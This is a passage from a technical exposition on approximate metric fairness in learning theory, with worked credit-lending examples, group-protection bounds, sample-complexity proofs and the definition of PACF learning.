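where x and x' are two people drawn independently from the population. Both α and γ are meant to be small constants. Setting both to zero gives perfect fairness again, except on pairs that occur with probability zero. The definition has also spread beyond known metrics. Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, use it where the learner never sees d and an auditor merely points out unfairly treated pairs.

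The slack γ limits how far any pair can exceed its permitted difference. With γ = 0.05, two applicants with the same credit score may have approval probabilities 5 percentage points apart. The lender could round the probabilities of a perfectly fair rule to the nearest 5 points, since rounding moves each of them by at most 2.5. Conversely, if d obeys the triangle inequality and no pair exceeds its permitted difference by more than γ, Shah's repair formula makes the predictor perfectly fair by moving each person's probability by at most γ/2.

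The share α limits how often larger violations occur, but not how large they are. A violating pair may consist of two identical applicants, one certain of approval and the other certain of refusal. (The ℓ1 fairness loss does account for the size of violations, because it averages the excess instead of counting them.) With α = 0.01, the lender can refuse any 0.5% of applicants outright, whatever their scores, provided it treats everyone else fairly, because pairs of one refused applicant and one other applicant make up just under 1% of all pairs. If 100,000 people apply in a year, the lender can refuse 500 of them this way, which could be everyone from 25 towns of the size mentioned above. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that individuals and small groups may face discrimination under their definition.

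### An example with five applicants

Suppose the population consists of five equally likely applicants, with distances given by the regulator's metric.

| Applicant | Score | Approval probability | Distance to A | to B | to C | to D | to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| B | 700 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| C | 700 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
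| D | 660 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| E | 560 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

Three pairs violate the exact condition. A and C differ by 0.45 when the metric permits 0.1, B and C differ by 0.40 when it permits no difference, and B and D differ by 0.25 when it permits 0.2. Two independent draws have 25 equally likely results, and each pair of different people accounts for two of them, so the violation rate with γ = 0 is 6/25, or 24%. With γ = 0.1, the excess of 0.05 between B and D no longer counts, and the rate falls to 16%. The predictor is therefore (0.16, 0.1)-approximately metric-fair. The rate reaches zero only at γ = 0.4, because B and C exceed their permitted difference by 0.40.

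### From pairs to people

An applicant who wants to know how often the lender treats people like them inconsistently learns little from a limit on pairs. For each person x, let the complaint rate c(x) be the share of the population with whom x forms a violating pair. In the example with γ = 0.1, C has a complaint rate of 40%, A and B have 20% each, and D and E have 0%. The average complaint rate is 16%, which equals the violation rate. The two are always equal, because drawing a random pair is the same as drawing one person and then another to compare them with.

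Rothblum and Yona show that if h is (α,γ)-approximately metric-fair and α₁·α₂ ≥ α, then at most a fraction α₁ of people have a complaint rate above α₂.

The proof is by contradiction. Let B be the set of people with c(x) > α₂, and suppose B makes up more than α₁ of the population. Complaint rates are never negative, so people outside B cannot lower the average below what B contributes:

$$\alpha\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[c(x)]\ \ge\ \Pr[x\in B]\cdot\mathbb{E}[c(x)\mid x\in B]\ >\ \alpha_1\alpha_2\ \ge\ \alpha.$$

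No number is greater than itself, so B cannot be that large.

With α = 0.01, at most 10% of people have a complaint against more than 10% of the population. The same predictor also satisfies the bound for every other pair of fractions whose product is 0.01, so at most 20% of people have a complaint against more than 5% of the population, and at most 2% have one against more than half.

In the technical sense used here, both members of a violating pair have a complaint, including the one who was treated better. A got better treatment than C but still has a complaint rate of 20%, so the 10% includes people who benefit from the inconsistency. It can also leave out people harmed by it, such as an applicant with an unusual record. If only 5% of the population is similar enough for the metric to restrict the comparison, that applicant's complaint rate cannot exceed 5%, however badly the lender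 treats them, and they may never count towards the 10%.

### From people to groups

A similar argument works for any collection of pairs. At most a fraction α of all pairs violate the condition, so in a collection that makes up a fraction s of all pairs, at most a fraction α/s can violate it.

If a group makes up a share p of the population, pairs whose first person is a member have share p, so at most α/p of the comparisons between members and the population are violations. Pairs of two members have share p², so the limit within the group is α/p². Pairs of one member and one outsider, in either order, have share 2p(1 − p), so the limit for those comparisons is α/(2p(1 − p)). The table gives these limits for α = 0.01.

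| Group's share of the population | Limit against the whole population | Limit against outsiders | Limit within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 20% | 5% | 3.1% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.6% | 100% |
| 5% | 20% | 10.5% | 100% |
| 2% | 50% | 25.5% | 100% |
| 1% | 100% | 50.5% | 100% |

A limit of 100% rules nothing out. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, the definition still protects members reasonably well against unequal treatment relative to outsiders, but not relative to each other.

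A lender can meet this guarantee and still treat a small group arbitrarily. Suppose 10% of applicants are new to credit and all receive a score of 400 by default, while everyone else scores at least 600. The regulator's distance between a newcomer and any established applicant is then 1, so the metric does not restrict that comparison. The lender approves newcomers born on odd days of the month and refuses those born on even days. If the two sets are equally large, half of all pairs of newcomers receive opposite decisions despite identical scores, which is the worst possible violation. But these pairs make up only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5% of all pairs, so the rule passes at α = 0.01 as long as the lender treats the other applicants fairly.

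*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes the definition as protecting all subgroups larger than α. This overstates the guarantee, because a group of size 2α can still receive inconsistent treatment in a quarter of its comparisons with outsiders. Rothblum and Yona promise protection only to groups "significantly larger than α".

### When similar pairs are rare

The lender could treat newcomers arbitrarily because they were similar only to one another, and pairs of newcomers were rare. A predictor can treat a whole population arbitrarily if similar pairs are rare throughout it. Two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so a pair with d(x,x') ≥ 1 − γ cannot violate the condition under any predictor. Let q be the share of pairs with d(x,x') < 1 − γ. Only these pairs can violate the condition, so every predictor's violation rate is at most q. If q ≤ α, every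 predictor passes, including one that decides every application by date of birth.

The hidden-counterpart metrics from Rothblum and Yona's hardness theorem are an extreme case. The predictor that reads the first bit is unfair to everyone, yet its violation rate of 2⁻ⁿ is far below any α a regulator would choose. Approximate fairness therefore allows this predictor and makes the learning task easy, but only by removing the fairness requirement.

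The lender's own metric does better. If scores were spread evenly between 300 and 850 and γ were 0.05, about 57% of pairs would be close enough for a violation. But only 3.6% of pairs would have scores within 10 points of each other. Applicants would care most about these comparisons, and a limit of α = 0.01 allows violations in up to 28% of them.

The relaxation is weaker for metrics that weigh many features separately. Suppose each person has k independent features, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the distance between two people is five times their largest difference on any feature, capped at 1. With γ = 0.05, q is about 34% for one feature, 4% for three and 0.5% for five. At α = 0.01, every model therefore satisfies the definition when there are five features. Perfect fairness also takes many records to guarantee under such metrics, so the relaxation is weakest where the lender most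 needs it.

The lender can respond by choosing α relative to q. It can estimate q before training anything, since that takes only the metric and a sample of applicants. Setting α = βq then has a simple meaning. Violations occur only among the pairs counted in q, so the requirement is the same as

$$\Pr\big[\,|h(x)-h(x')|>d(x,x')+\gamma\ \big|\ d(x,x')<1-\gamma\,\big]\le\beta.$$

With five features and β = 0.05, α would have to be about 0.00024. Checking a rate that small takes a lot of data, and only about 12 of the 2,500 non-overlapping pairs in the lender's records would be similar enough to matter.

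A regulator who worries mainly about near-identical applicants could condition on a smaller distance. Shah studies a rule of this form for a fixed pool of people. Every pair within a distance threshold must have scores at most ε apart, and other pairs are unrestricted. Shah notes that the choice of pairs then determines who is protected. If the rule compares people only within their own community, a predictor may score everyone in one community 0 and everyone in another 1.

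Conditioning on similar pairs also gives more weight to people with common profiles, because they appear in more of those pairs. Many audits avoid this by comparing each person with their k nearest neighbours, so that everyone has the same number of comparisons. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) shows that small errors in the records can change who the neighbours are, and therefore the audit's result, even if the predictions stay the same. The neighbours are certain to stay the same only if the gap in distance between the last neighbour and the next person is more than four times the largest error. If an applicant's tenth-nearest neighbour is 20 points away and the eleventh is 22 points away, errors of half a point may be enough to swap them. For someone with an unusual record, even the ten nearest people may not be at all similar. Some later definitions instead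 compare each person with the worst-treated similar person.

### Groups that nobody has named

Rothblum and Yona defend their definition on the grounds that it protects every sufficiently large group, while related notions protect only groups specified in advance. The limits in the table apply to any such group, whether it consists of left-handed applicants, applicants from coastal towns, or even people a critic selects after studying the predictor.

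A classifier can easily pass fairness checks on a short list of groups while treating a subgroup unfairly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population split evenly and independently by race (black or white) and gender. A classifier that accepts only black men and white women accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it passes a check on either attribute alone while rejecting every black woman. If all these people are alike under the metric, half of all random pairs violate the fairness condition, so the classifier fails for any α below 0.5, even if nobody has specified black women as a group to check.

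Kearns and colleagues respond by extending the list to a very large class of groups, such as all combinations of protected attributes. They multiply the gap between each group's acceptance rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, p, and limit the result. The permitted gap therefore grows like 1/p as groups get smaller, just as α/p does. But the list can't include every possible group. In the version of their standard that compares error rates, any imperfect classifier would be unfair to the group of people it misclassified. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) can't include every group either. It requires predicted probabilities to match actual outcomes within each listed group, and doing this for every group would essentially require perfect predictions.

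Approximate metric fairness avoids the obstacle because it does not involve outcomes, and no group can contain more violating pairs than the whole population does. The violation rate across the population therefore limits the number of violations in every group. This rate is easy to estimate for a given predictor by counting violations among random pairs, whereas Kearns and colleagues prove that checking a rich class of groups is computationally hard in the worst case. But a constant predictor passes the metric test for every group, even if it badly underestimates how many members of some group would repay. Checking calibration within that group would reveal the error.

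Kim and colleagues also use a list, but theirs contains sets of pairs. For each listed set, the average difference in treatment may exceed the average distance by at most a tolerance τ. They call approximate metric fairness "more strict" than their own notion, and a simple bound shows why for large sets. In a set containing a share s of all pairs, treatment differs by at most the pair's distance plus γ for non-violating pairs. Violating pairs make up at most α/s of the set, and their treatment differs by at most 1. An approximately fair predictor therefore meets their condition with τ = γ + α/s on every set of that size, listed or not.

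The comparison reverses for small sets because α/s grows while τ stays fixed. Kim and colleagues describe two populations, one with better credit on average, that both include qualified borrowers who deserve similar treatment. If fairness were checked only between the two populations as a whole, a lender could favour everyone in the first over everyone in the second. Suppose qualified borrowers from the first population make up 10% of all applicants and those from the second make up 5%. Pairs with one person from each qualified group then make up 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1% of all pairs. With α = 0.01, the lender could treat every such pair unfairly and still pass if it had no other violations.

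If those pairs are on Kim and colleagues' list, the lender cannot do this. Suppose their average distance is 0.02 and τ is 0.03. The average difference in treatment is then at most 0.05, so at most a quarter of the pairs can have a difference in treatment above 0.2. A lender that knows the metric can apply both tests, with a separate limit for each small group that someone has identified and the overall violation rate for groups that no one has thought of.

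## How many samples does the fairness guarantee need?

The lender needs 185 independent pairs, or 370 people, to estimate the violation rate of one fixed predictor to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality. A guarantee that holds for every predictor in H at once requires more pairs.

Fairness can overfit in the same way as accuracy. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025), Laakom, Chen and colleagues trained neural networks on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The gap between groups was larger on new people than on the training data, especially when the training set was small. Some methods meant to make the networks fairer increased the difference between the training gap and the gap on new people, sometimes doubling it. These experiments measured group fairness. For metric fairness, the basic guarantee is a theorem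 by Rothblum and Yona.

### The uniform convergence theorem

Write V_γ(h) for the true violation rate of h with slack γ, and V̂_γ(h) for its empirical violation rate on (m − 1)/2 disjoint pairs from a sample of m people, where m is odd and one person stays unpaired. Choose any number G ≥ 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every h in H satisfies

$$V_{\gamma+1/G}(h)-\Delta_m\ \le\ \widehat V_\gamma(h)\ \le\ V_{\gamma-1/G}(h)+\Delta_m,$$

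$$\Delta_m=2G\left(4\widehat R_{\frac{m-1}{2}}(H)+\frac{4+17\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)}}{\sqrt{m-1}}\right).$$

The lender mostly cares about the inequality on the left. Suppose G = 10 and 2% of the sampled pairs exceed their permitted difference by more than 0.05. Then at most 2% + Δ_m of all pairs in the population exceed it by more than 0.15. A larger G reduces the slack 1/G but increases Δ_m in proportion.

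### The proof, one operation at a time

Because pairs that share a person are dependent, Rothblum and Yona use a matching, in which each person belongs to only one pair. The standard theory then applies to the N pairs. The lender can use any matching that it fixes before looking at the records, for example by pairing applicants in order of arrival. A lender that paired low scorers with high scorers could hide its violations, because the metric permits large differences between such people.

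Whether a pair violates the condition depends on |h(x) − h(x')| − d(x,x'). The proof constructs this expression from h in steps, bounding the Rademacher complexity at each step.

It starts with the differences h(x) − h(x'). Splitting the supremum into two can only increase it, so

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{h}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\big(h(x_i)-h(x_i')\big)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\sup_{h}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i h(x_i)+\mathbb{E}\sup_{h}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(-\sigma_i)h(x_i').$$

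Each term on the right equals R_N(H), because −σᵢ is also a fair random sign. The class of differences therefore has complexity at most 2R_N(H).

By the contraction lemma, applying a function with slope at most G to every value multiplies the complexity by at most G. The absolute value has slope at most 1, so after we apply it, the complexity is still at most 2R_N(H).

Subtracting d does not change the Rademacher complexity. The learner knows the metric, so d is one fixed function, and the sum of −σᵢd(xᵢ,xᵢ') is the same for every h. That sum therefore comes out of the supremum, and its average over the random signs is zero. This step uses no property of d, not even the triangle inequality, so the theorem also covers the hidden-counterpart metrics that make perfect fairness computationally hard. If a lender had to pick d from a collection of candidate metrics, the bound would be looser, because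 the supremum would run over metrics as well as predictors.

The last operation turns the excess into a verdict, which is 1 if it is above γ and 0 otherwise. This step function jumps at γ, so it has no finite slope and the contraction lemma doesn't apply. Rothblum and Yona replace it with a ramp:

$$\tau(u)=\begin{cases}0 & u\le\gamma\\ G(u-\gamma) & \gamma<u<\gamma+1/G\\ 1 & u\ge\gamma+1/G.\end{cases}$$

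Kim, Ohn and colleagues (2022), in *SLIDE*, use the same ramp to train fair models, and named it after its resemblance to a playground slide. It has slope G, so the class of ramp losses has complexity at most 2G·R_N(H). It also never exceeds the step at γ and never falls below the step at γ + 1/G. If T(h) and T̂(h) are the averages of the ramp over the population and over the matched pairs, then

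$$V_{\gamma+1/G}(h)\ \le\ T(h)\ \le\ \widehat T(h)+\Delta\ \le\ \widehat V_\gamma(h)+\Delta.$$

The Rademacher bound supplies the middle inequality, and the other two follow from the position of the ramp. The extra slack 1/G is therefore just the width of the ramp. For the other half of the theorem, the same argument works with a ramp that starts at γ − 1/G. With the complexities given here, the error term is

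$$\Delta=4G\,R_N(H)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

### The number of people

Suppose R_m(H) = r/√m, as for linear predictors of bounded norm. The lender is willing to add ε_γ to the slack and ε_α to the violation rate, so it sets G = 1/ε_γ and requires Δ_m ≤ ε_α. In the published Δ_m, everything shrinks like G/√m, so √m must be of order (r + √ln(1/δ))/(ε_α ε_γ). Squaring gives Rothblum and Yona's sample size,

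$$m=O\left(\frac{r^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_\alpha^2\,\varepsilon_\gamma^2}\right),$$

when r and ln(1/δ) are at least 1. *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention* (2019) applies the theorem to linear models. Ordinary accuracy bounds also contain 1/ε². The additional factor of 1/ε_γ² comes from the slope of the ramp. Halving one tolerance makes the lender collect four times as many records, and halving both makes it collect 16 times as many.

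The constants matter too. Take again the linear predictors h(x) = (1 + ⟨w,x⟩)/2 with ‖w‖ ≤ 1. For linear functions of norm at most 1, Rothblum and Yona's corollary gives

$$\Delta_m=2G\cdot\frac{4+4\sqrt2+17\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)}}{\sqrt{m-1}}.$$

With G = 10 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 4 + 5.7 + 35.6, or about 45.2, and multiplying by 2G gives 905. To bring Δ_m down to 0.1, the lender needs (905/0.1)² people, which is about 82 million. With its 5,000 records, Δ_m is about 12.8, which is useless as a bound on a share. For a target of α = 0.01, ε_α = 0.005 and ε_γ = 0.05 would be more sensible, but the lender would then need 131 billion people.

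The richness of the class contributes only 5.7 of the 45.2. Even for a class containing a single predictor, which has complexity zero, the general formula gives a sample size of 63 million people, compared with 370 from Hoeffding's inequality.

Most of the 82 million comes from the term 17√ln(4/δ). Rothblum and Yona state their bound using the empirical Rademacher complexity, which a learner can measure on its own sample. Switching from the true complexity to the empirical one adds an error of order √(ln(4/δ)/N), and they make the switch after the ramp has already multiplied the complexity by 8G. For linear predictors the switch is unnecessary, because we know in advance that R_N(H) is at most 1/(2√N). Rothblum and Yona also use a version of the contraction lemma with an extra factor of 2, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook version avoids, and they add 2/√N to the complexity for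 the metric. (One line of their proof loses a factor of 2, but these surpluses more than make up for it, so the theorem stands.)

The simpler error term at the end of the proof gives Δ = (20 + 1.36)/√N for the same predictors. Δ falls to 0.1 at 45,617 pairs, or about 91,000 people. The lender gets the same guarantee with about 900 times fewer people.

### Finite classes and rounded weights

The ramp is unnecessary if H is finite. For each predictor, the verdicts on the N matched pairs are independent zeros and ones, so the accuracy formula for finite classes, which comes from adding up the predictors' failure probabilities (a union bound), applies with N pairs in place of m people. Each pair contains two people, so the lender needs twice as many people as for accuracy. With a thousand candidate predictors and ε_α = δ = 0.05, it needs 4,240 people. The slack γ is the same in the sample and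 in the population.

The same argument works for linear predictors if we round their weight vectors to a finite set. With k features, 41^k vectors are enough to ensure that every w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 lies within 0.05 of one of them. Moving w to the nearest vector changes h(x) − h(x') by at most 0.05. The union bound therefore extends to every linear predictor with a total slack of 0.1, half for moving to the nearby vector in the sample and half for moving back in the population.

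With ε_α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 4,100 people for ten features and 37,500 for a hundred. The sample size now grows only like ln(1/ε_γ), but also in proportion to k. Kim, Ohn and colleagues find the same logarithmic dependence for the ramp when the predictors are linear functions of a fixed number of features. They point out that multiplying the complexity by the slope gives a poor bound when the ramp is steep.

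### Counting half-spaces

For linear predictors with k features, even this slack is avoidable. Write u = x − x' for the difference between two people's features and s = d(x,x') for their distance. The pair violates the condition when

⟨w,u⟩/2 − s > γ or −⟨w,u⟩/2 − s > γ.

Each inequality describes a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, in the coordinates (u,s). The violating pairs therefore form a union of two half-spaces, whatever the metric is. Even if H contains infinitely many predictors, they can divide N pairs into violating and non-violating in only a limited number of ways, which we can count.

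Assume γ > 0 and set p = u/(2(s + γ)). The pair violates the condition exactly when ⟨w,p⟩ > 1 or ⟨w,−p⟩ > 1. So the verdicts on N pairs depend only on which of the 2N points ±p lie in the half-space of points z with ⟨w,z⟩ > 1. By Sauer's lemma, the standard counting result in VC theory, such half-spaces can pick out at most (2eN/k)^k different subsets of these points. The union bound's logarithm of |H| now gives way to the logarithm of this count, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

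$$\big|V_\gamma(h)-\widehat V_\gamma(h)\big|\ \le\ 2\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(2eN/k)}{2N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\quad\text{for every linear } h.$$

The table compares the routes for linear predictors with ε_α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Route | Extra slack in γ | People, 10 features | People, 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, Rothblum and Yona's constants | 0.1 | 82 million | 82 million |
| Ramp, sharper constants | 0.1 | 91,000 | 91,000 |
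| Rounded weights | 0.1 | 4,100 | 37,500 |
| Half-space count | none | 46,000 | 395,000 |

Rounding is the better choice for a lender whose application form is of ordinary length. The ramp is best with many hundreds of features, or with kernel methods, which use linear predictors in spaces of very high or infinite dimension. The half-space count also requires h(x) − h(x') to be a linear function of x − x'. Logistic predictors don't meet this condition, so they would need a different count.

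### Using all the pairs

A matching uses 2,500 of the lender's 12.5 million pairs. Averaging over all the pairs seems better, and there is a well-developed theory of such averages, called U-statistics. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis apply it to ranking in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, where a rule decides which of two people is, for instance, the better credit risk.

Every bound for a matching also holds for all pairs. The average over all pairs equals the result of averaging within each possible matching and then averaging across matchings. So the worst error over H of the all-pairs average is at most the average of the matchings' worst errors. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis concede that this argument gains nothing from the extra pairs, and Rothblum and Yona likewise note that using all the pairs does not make their bound converge faster.

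To see when the extra pairs help, we need the complaint rates c(x) from the previous section, whose average is V_γ(h). A decomposition due to Wassily Hoeffding splits the error of the all-pairs average into

$$\frac2m\sum_{i=1}^m\big(c(x_i)-V_\gamma(h)\big)+W,$$

where W has a variance of order 1/m². For large m, the variance of the all-pairs average is therefore about 4Var(c)/m. The variance for a matching is 2V(1 − V)/m, with V short for V_γ(h), and this is never smaller than 4Var(c)/m.

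How much the lender gains depends on how evenly the predictor spreads its violations:

- Suppose all applicants have identical scores and the lender approves those born on odd days of the month. If half of them are, everyone has a complaint rate of 50%, so Var(c) = 0. With 5,000 records, the standard error is 1 percentage point for a matching and about 0.014 points for all pairs.
- Suppose instead that the lender refuses 0.5% of these applicants and approves the rest. The refused applicants have complaint rates near 100% and the others have 0.5%. Using all pairs now reduces the variance by only about 1%.

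All pairs therefore help least when the lender singles out a small group, which is often the case that a regulator worries about.

The computation grows with the square of the sample size. A million people form about 500 billion pairs, and a training algorithm has to evaluate them repeatedly. Clémençon, Bellet and Colin (2015), in *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove that a random selection of about as many pairs as there are people preserves the learning rate, √(ln m/m). Using all pairs from a small subsample takes as much computation but gives a much slower rate. The next table uses the population of five applicants from the previous section, with γ = 0.1, a true violation rate of 16% and a sample of 5,000.

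| Pairs used | Number of pairs | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A matching | 2,500 | 0.73 |
| Random pairs from the whole sample | 5,000 | 0.67 |
| All pairs among 100 people | 4,950 | 3.0 |
| All pairs | 12,497,500 | 0.42 |

These figures are for one fixed predictor. For a learner that searches a class, Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis prove rates faster than 1/√m in ranking if the variance of the quantity that corresponds to c is at most a constant times the excess risk raised to the power a. The excess risk is how much more often a ranking rule errs than the best possible rule. Under this condition, the rate is about (1/m)^(1/(2−a)), up to logarithmic factors. The condition always holds for a = 0, which gives the usual rate of 1/√m, and the rate improves to 1/m if it holds for a = 1.

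Metric fairness satisfies the corresponding condition with a = 1. The best possible violation rate is zero, which any constant predictor achieves, and because c lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most its mean V. A lender that accepts only predictors with very few violations in the sample therefore gets the fast rate, even if it uses only the pairs in the matching. With a million candidate predictors and δ = 0.05, a lender that accepts only predictors with no violations on the matching needs 1,682 pairs, or 3,364 people, to guarantee a true violation rate of at most 1%. Estimating every candidate's rate to within 1 percentage point by the union bound would take 175,000 people.

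### Is the dependence on ε_γ necessary?

Rothblum and Yona's theorem has no matching lower bound. The factor 1/ε_γ² isn't necessary for every class, because finite classes and linear predictors with a fixed number of features generalise with no extra slack. An example shows that the factor is necessary for linear predictors with an unlimited number of features.

Suppose a population has 4,800 equally likely people in two groups of equal size. One feature records a person's group, and each person also has a feature that nobody else has. The metric requires everyone to be treated alike, and γ = 0.1. The lender samples 2,400 people with replacement, which leaves about 61% of the population unseen. A predictor with a weight vector of norm at most 1 can give the two groups probabilities exactly 0.1 apart, then raise the probability for every unseen person in the favoured group by slightly more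 than 0.005 and lower it for every unseen person in the other group by the same amount.

No pair in the sample violates the condition. In the population, 18% of pairs consist of two unseen people from different groups, and all of these differ by more than 0.11. So 2,400 people are too few for ε_γ = 0.01 and any ε_α below 0.18. The norm limits the predictor to shifting about 1/(2ε_γ²) people by an amount of order ε_γ. A smaller ε_γ allows a larger population of this kind, so the sample has to grow with it.

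A variant shows that the required sample size depends on the product of the two tolerances. In a larger sample nearly everybody appears, but some people appear less often than expected. If a predictor exceeds the limit only on pairs of these under-represented people from different groups, its empirical violation rate is too low by order √(D/m), where D is the size of the population. Since D can be about 1/(2ε_γ²), keeping this error below ε_α takes a sample of order 1/(ε_α² ε_γ²). Rothblum and Yona's bound therefore has the correct dependence on the tolerances for this class, up to constants. However, the example only rules out uniform convergence with smaller samples, and a learner that avoids such contrived predictors might need fewer people.

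The slack also matters less if few pairs lie just above the limit. V_γ(h) and V_{γ+1/G}(h) differ by the share of pairs whose excess is above γ but at most γ + 1/G. Kim, Ohn and colleagues assume that the corresponding share in their setting is at most M/G, where the constant M depends on the predictor. The lender can then keep γ as it is and add M/G to the violation rate instead. If Δ grows in proportion to G, the total error shrinks only like m^(−1/4), even with the best choice of G. With the logarithmic dependence, G can grow like √m, and the total error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√m. Kim, Ohn and colleagues suggest estimating M from the data after training and, for example, rejecting a model if the added term exceeds 10% of its violation rate.

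## Can accuracy and fairness be guaranteed together?

A lender can meet any fairness limit by approving everyone, so it also needs an accuracy guarantee. Suppose its class H contains four rules with the following true error rates and violation rates.

| Rule | Error | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 20% | 0% |
| Gentle slope | 12% | 0.2% |
| Steep slope | 8% | 4% |
| No restriction | 3% | 30% |

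If the regulator permits a violation rate of 5%, the lender can do no better than the steep rule. But the lender doesn't know the figures in the table and has to use its sample to choose a rule.

### The definition of PACF learning

Rothblum and Yona call the lender's goal probably approximately correct and fair (PACF) learning. Write V_γ(h) for the true violation rate with slack γ, as before. An algorithm PACF-learns H if, for every metric and every population, a large enough sample gives it a predictor h that satisfies both of these conditions with probability at least 1 − δ:

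$$V_\gamma(h)\le\alpha,$$

$$\mathrm{err}(h)\ \le\ \min\big\{\mathrm{err}(h')\,:\,h'\in H,\ V_{\gamma-\varepsilon_\gamma}(h')\le\alpha-\varepsilon_\alpha\big\}+\varepsilon.$$

The regulator sets α and γ, and the output must meet these limits in the population. The lender accepts an error up to ε higher than that of the benchmark, the best sufficiently fair predictor in H. The benchmark must meet slightly stricter fairness limits than the output, and the tolerances ε_α and ε_γ set the difference. The probability that the output fails the fairness condition, the accuracy condition or both may be at most δ. The required sample size may grow only polynomially as the tolerances shrink.

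The stricter limits are necessary because a sample cannot reliably distinguish a violation rate of exactly 5% from one of 5.001%. Suppose the steep rule's rate were exactly 5%. A learner that almost never returns a rule above the limit would have to reject the steep rule in a population where its rate was 5.001%. Samples from the two populations look nearly the same, so the learner would usually reject the rule at 5% too. With ε_α = 1%, the learner only has to compete with rules whose rate is at most 4%, which leaves some room for sampling error.

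In *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2021) instead apply the allowance to the output. Their learner competes with the best (α,γ)-fair predictor but may return one that is only (α + ε_α, γ + ε_γ)-fair. The two versions are equivalent after a change of parameters, but a regulator with a fixed legal limit would prefer Rothblum and Yona's.

Neither tolerance can exceed its limit. If ε_α is larger than α, the benchmark class is empty because no predictor has a negative violation rate. If ε_γ is larger than γ, even approving everyone violates the condition for two applicants at distance zero. With α = 0.01, the lender therefore needs an ε_α of at most 0.01, which takes a lot of data.

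### A metric that rules out accuracy

The benchmark excludes the unrestricted rule, which has 3% error, because Rothblum and Yona treat fairness as a requirement that a firm may not relax to gain accuracy. For some metrics, no accurate predictor meets this requirement.

Suppose every applicant has a credit score of 700, so the regulator's distance between any two of them is zero. Half of them will repay, and one field on the application form, which the metric ignores, predicts exactly who will. A rule that uses this field makes no errors, but in half of all pairs it treats the two applicants as differently as possible.

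Any approximately fair predictor does badly here. Take a random applicant x who will repay and a random applicant x' who won't. Their errors are 1 − h(x) and h(x'), which add up to 1 − (h(x) − h(x')). Pairs with one applicant of each kind make up half of all pairs, so at most a share 2α of them can violate the condition. The gap h(x) − h(x') is at most 1 for those and at most γ for the rest. Averaging gives

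$$\mathrm{err}(h)\ \ge\ \frac12-\frac{\gamma}{2}-\alpha(1-\gamma).$$

With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the error is at least 46.5%, however complex the predictor is. Perfectly fair predictors were also useless under the hidden-counterpart metrics, but approximate fairness allowed accurate ones there because counterparts were rare. Approximate fairness hardly helps in this population because every pair is similar.

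The guarantee therefore compares the output only with fair predictors. Like the accuracy guarantee it extends, it is also agnostic, meaning that it does not assume some predictor in H makes no errors. Learning theorists often start with the easier case in which one does, called realisable. Here, even if the rule that uses the decisive field belonged to H and generated every outcome, a fair learner could not match its accuracy.

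### Minimising error among rules that pass a fairness test

If computing time is no object, the lender can use constrained empirical risk minimisation. It discards every predictor in H that looks too unfair on the sample and returns the most accurate of the rest. The fairness test has to be slightly stricter than the regulator's limits, to leave room for sampling error. One choice is to keep h only if

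$$\widehat V_{\gamma-\varepsilon_\gamma/2}(h)\ \le\ \alpha-\varepsilon_\alpha/2.$$

Let ĥ be the predictor that the lender returns. The uniform convergence theorem for fairness has an error term Δ and an extra slack 1/G. Set G = 2/ε_γ and take a sample large enough that Δ ≤ ε_α/2. Then

$$V_\gamma(\hat h)\ \le\ \widehat V_{\gamma-\varepsilon_\gamma/2}(\hat h)+\Delta\ \le\ \alpha,$$

so ĥ meets the regulator's limits.

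For accuracy, write êrr for the empirical error and h° for the benchmark predictor. With a sample large enough that empirical and true error differ by at most ε/2 for every predictor in H,

$$\mathrm{err}(\hat h)\ \le\ \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(\hat h)+\frac\varepsilon2\ \le\ \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h^\circ)+\frac\varepsilon2\ \le\ \mathrm{err}(h^\circ)+\varepsilon.$$

This is the usual argument for accuracy, except that the middle inequality is guaranteed only if h° passed the fairness test. The lender minimised error only over the predictors that passed, so if h° failed, ĥ may have a much higher error than h°. In the example with four rules and ε_α = 1%, the test rejects any rule with an empirical violation rate above 4.5%. In an unlucky sample, the steep rule could have a rate of 5%, and the lender would then have to use the gentle rule, which has an error of 12%.

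The other direction of the fairness theorem rules this out:

$$\widehat V_{\gamma-\varepsilon_\gamma/2}(h^\circ)\ \le\ V_{\gamma-\varepsilon_\gamma}(h^\circ)+\Delta\ \le\ \alpha-\varepsilon_\alpha+\frac{\varepsilon_\alpha}2\ =\ \alpha-\frac{\varepsilon_\alpha}2.$$

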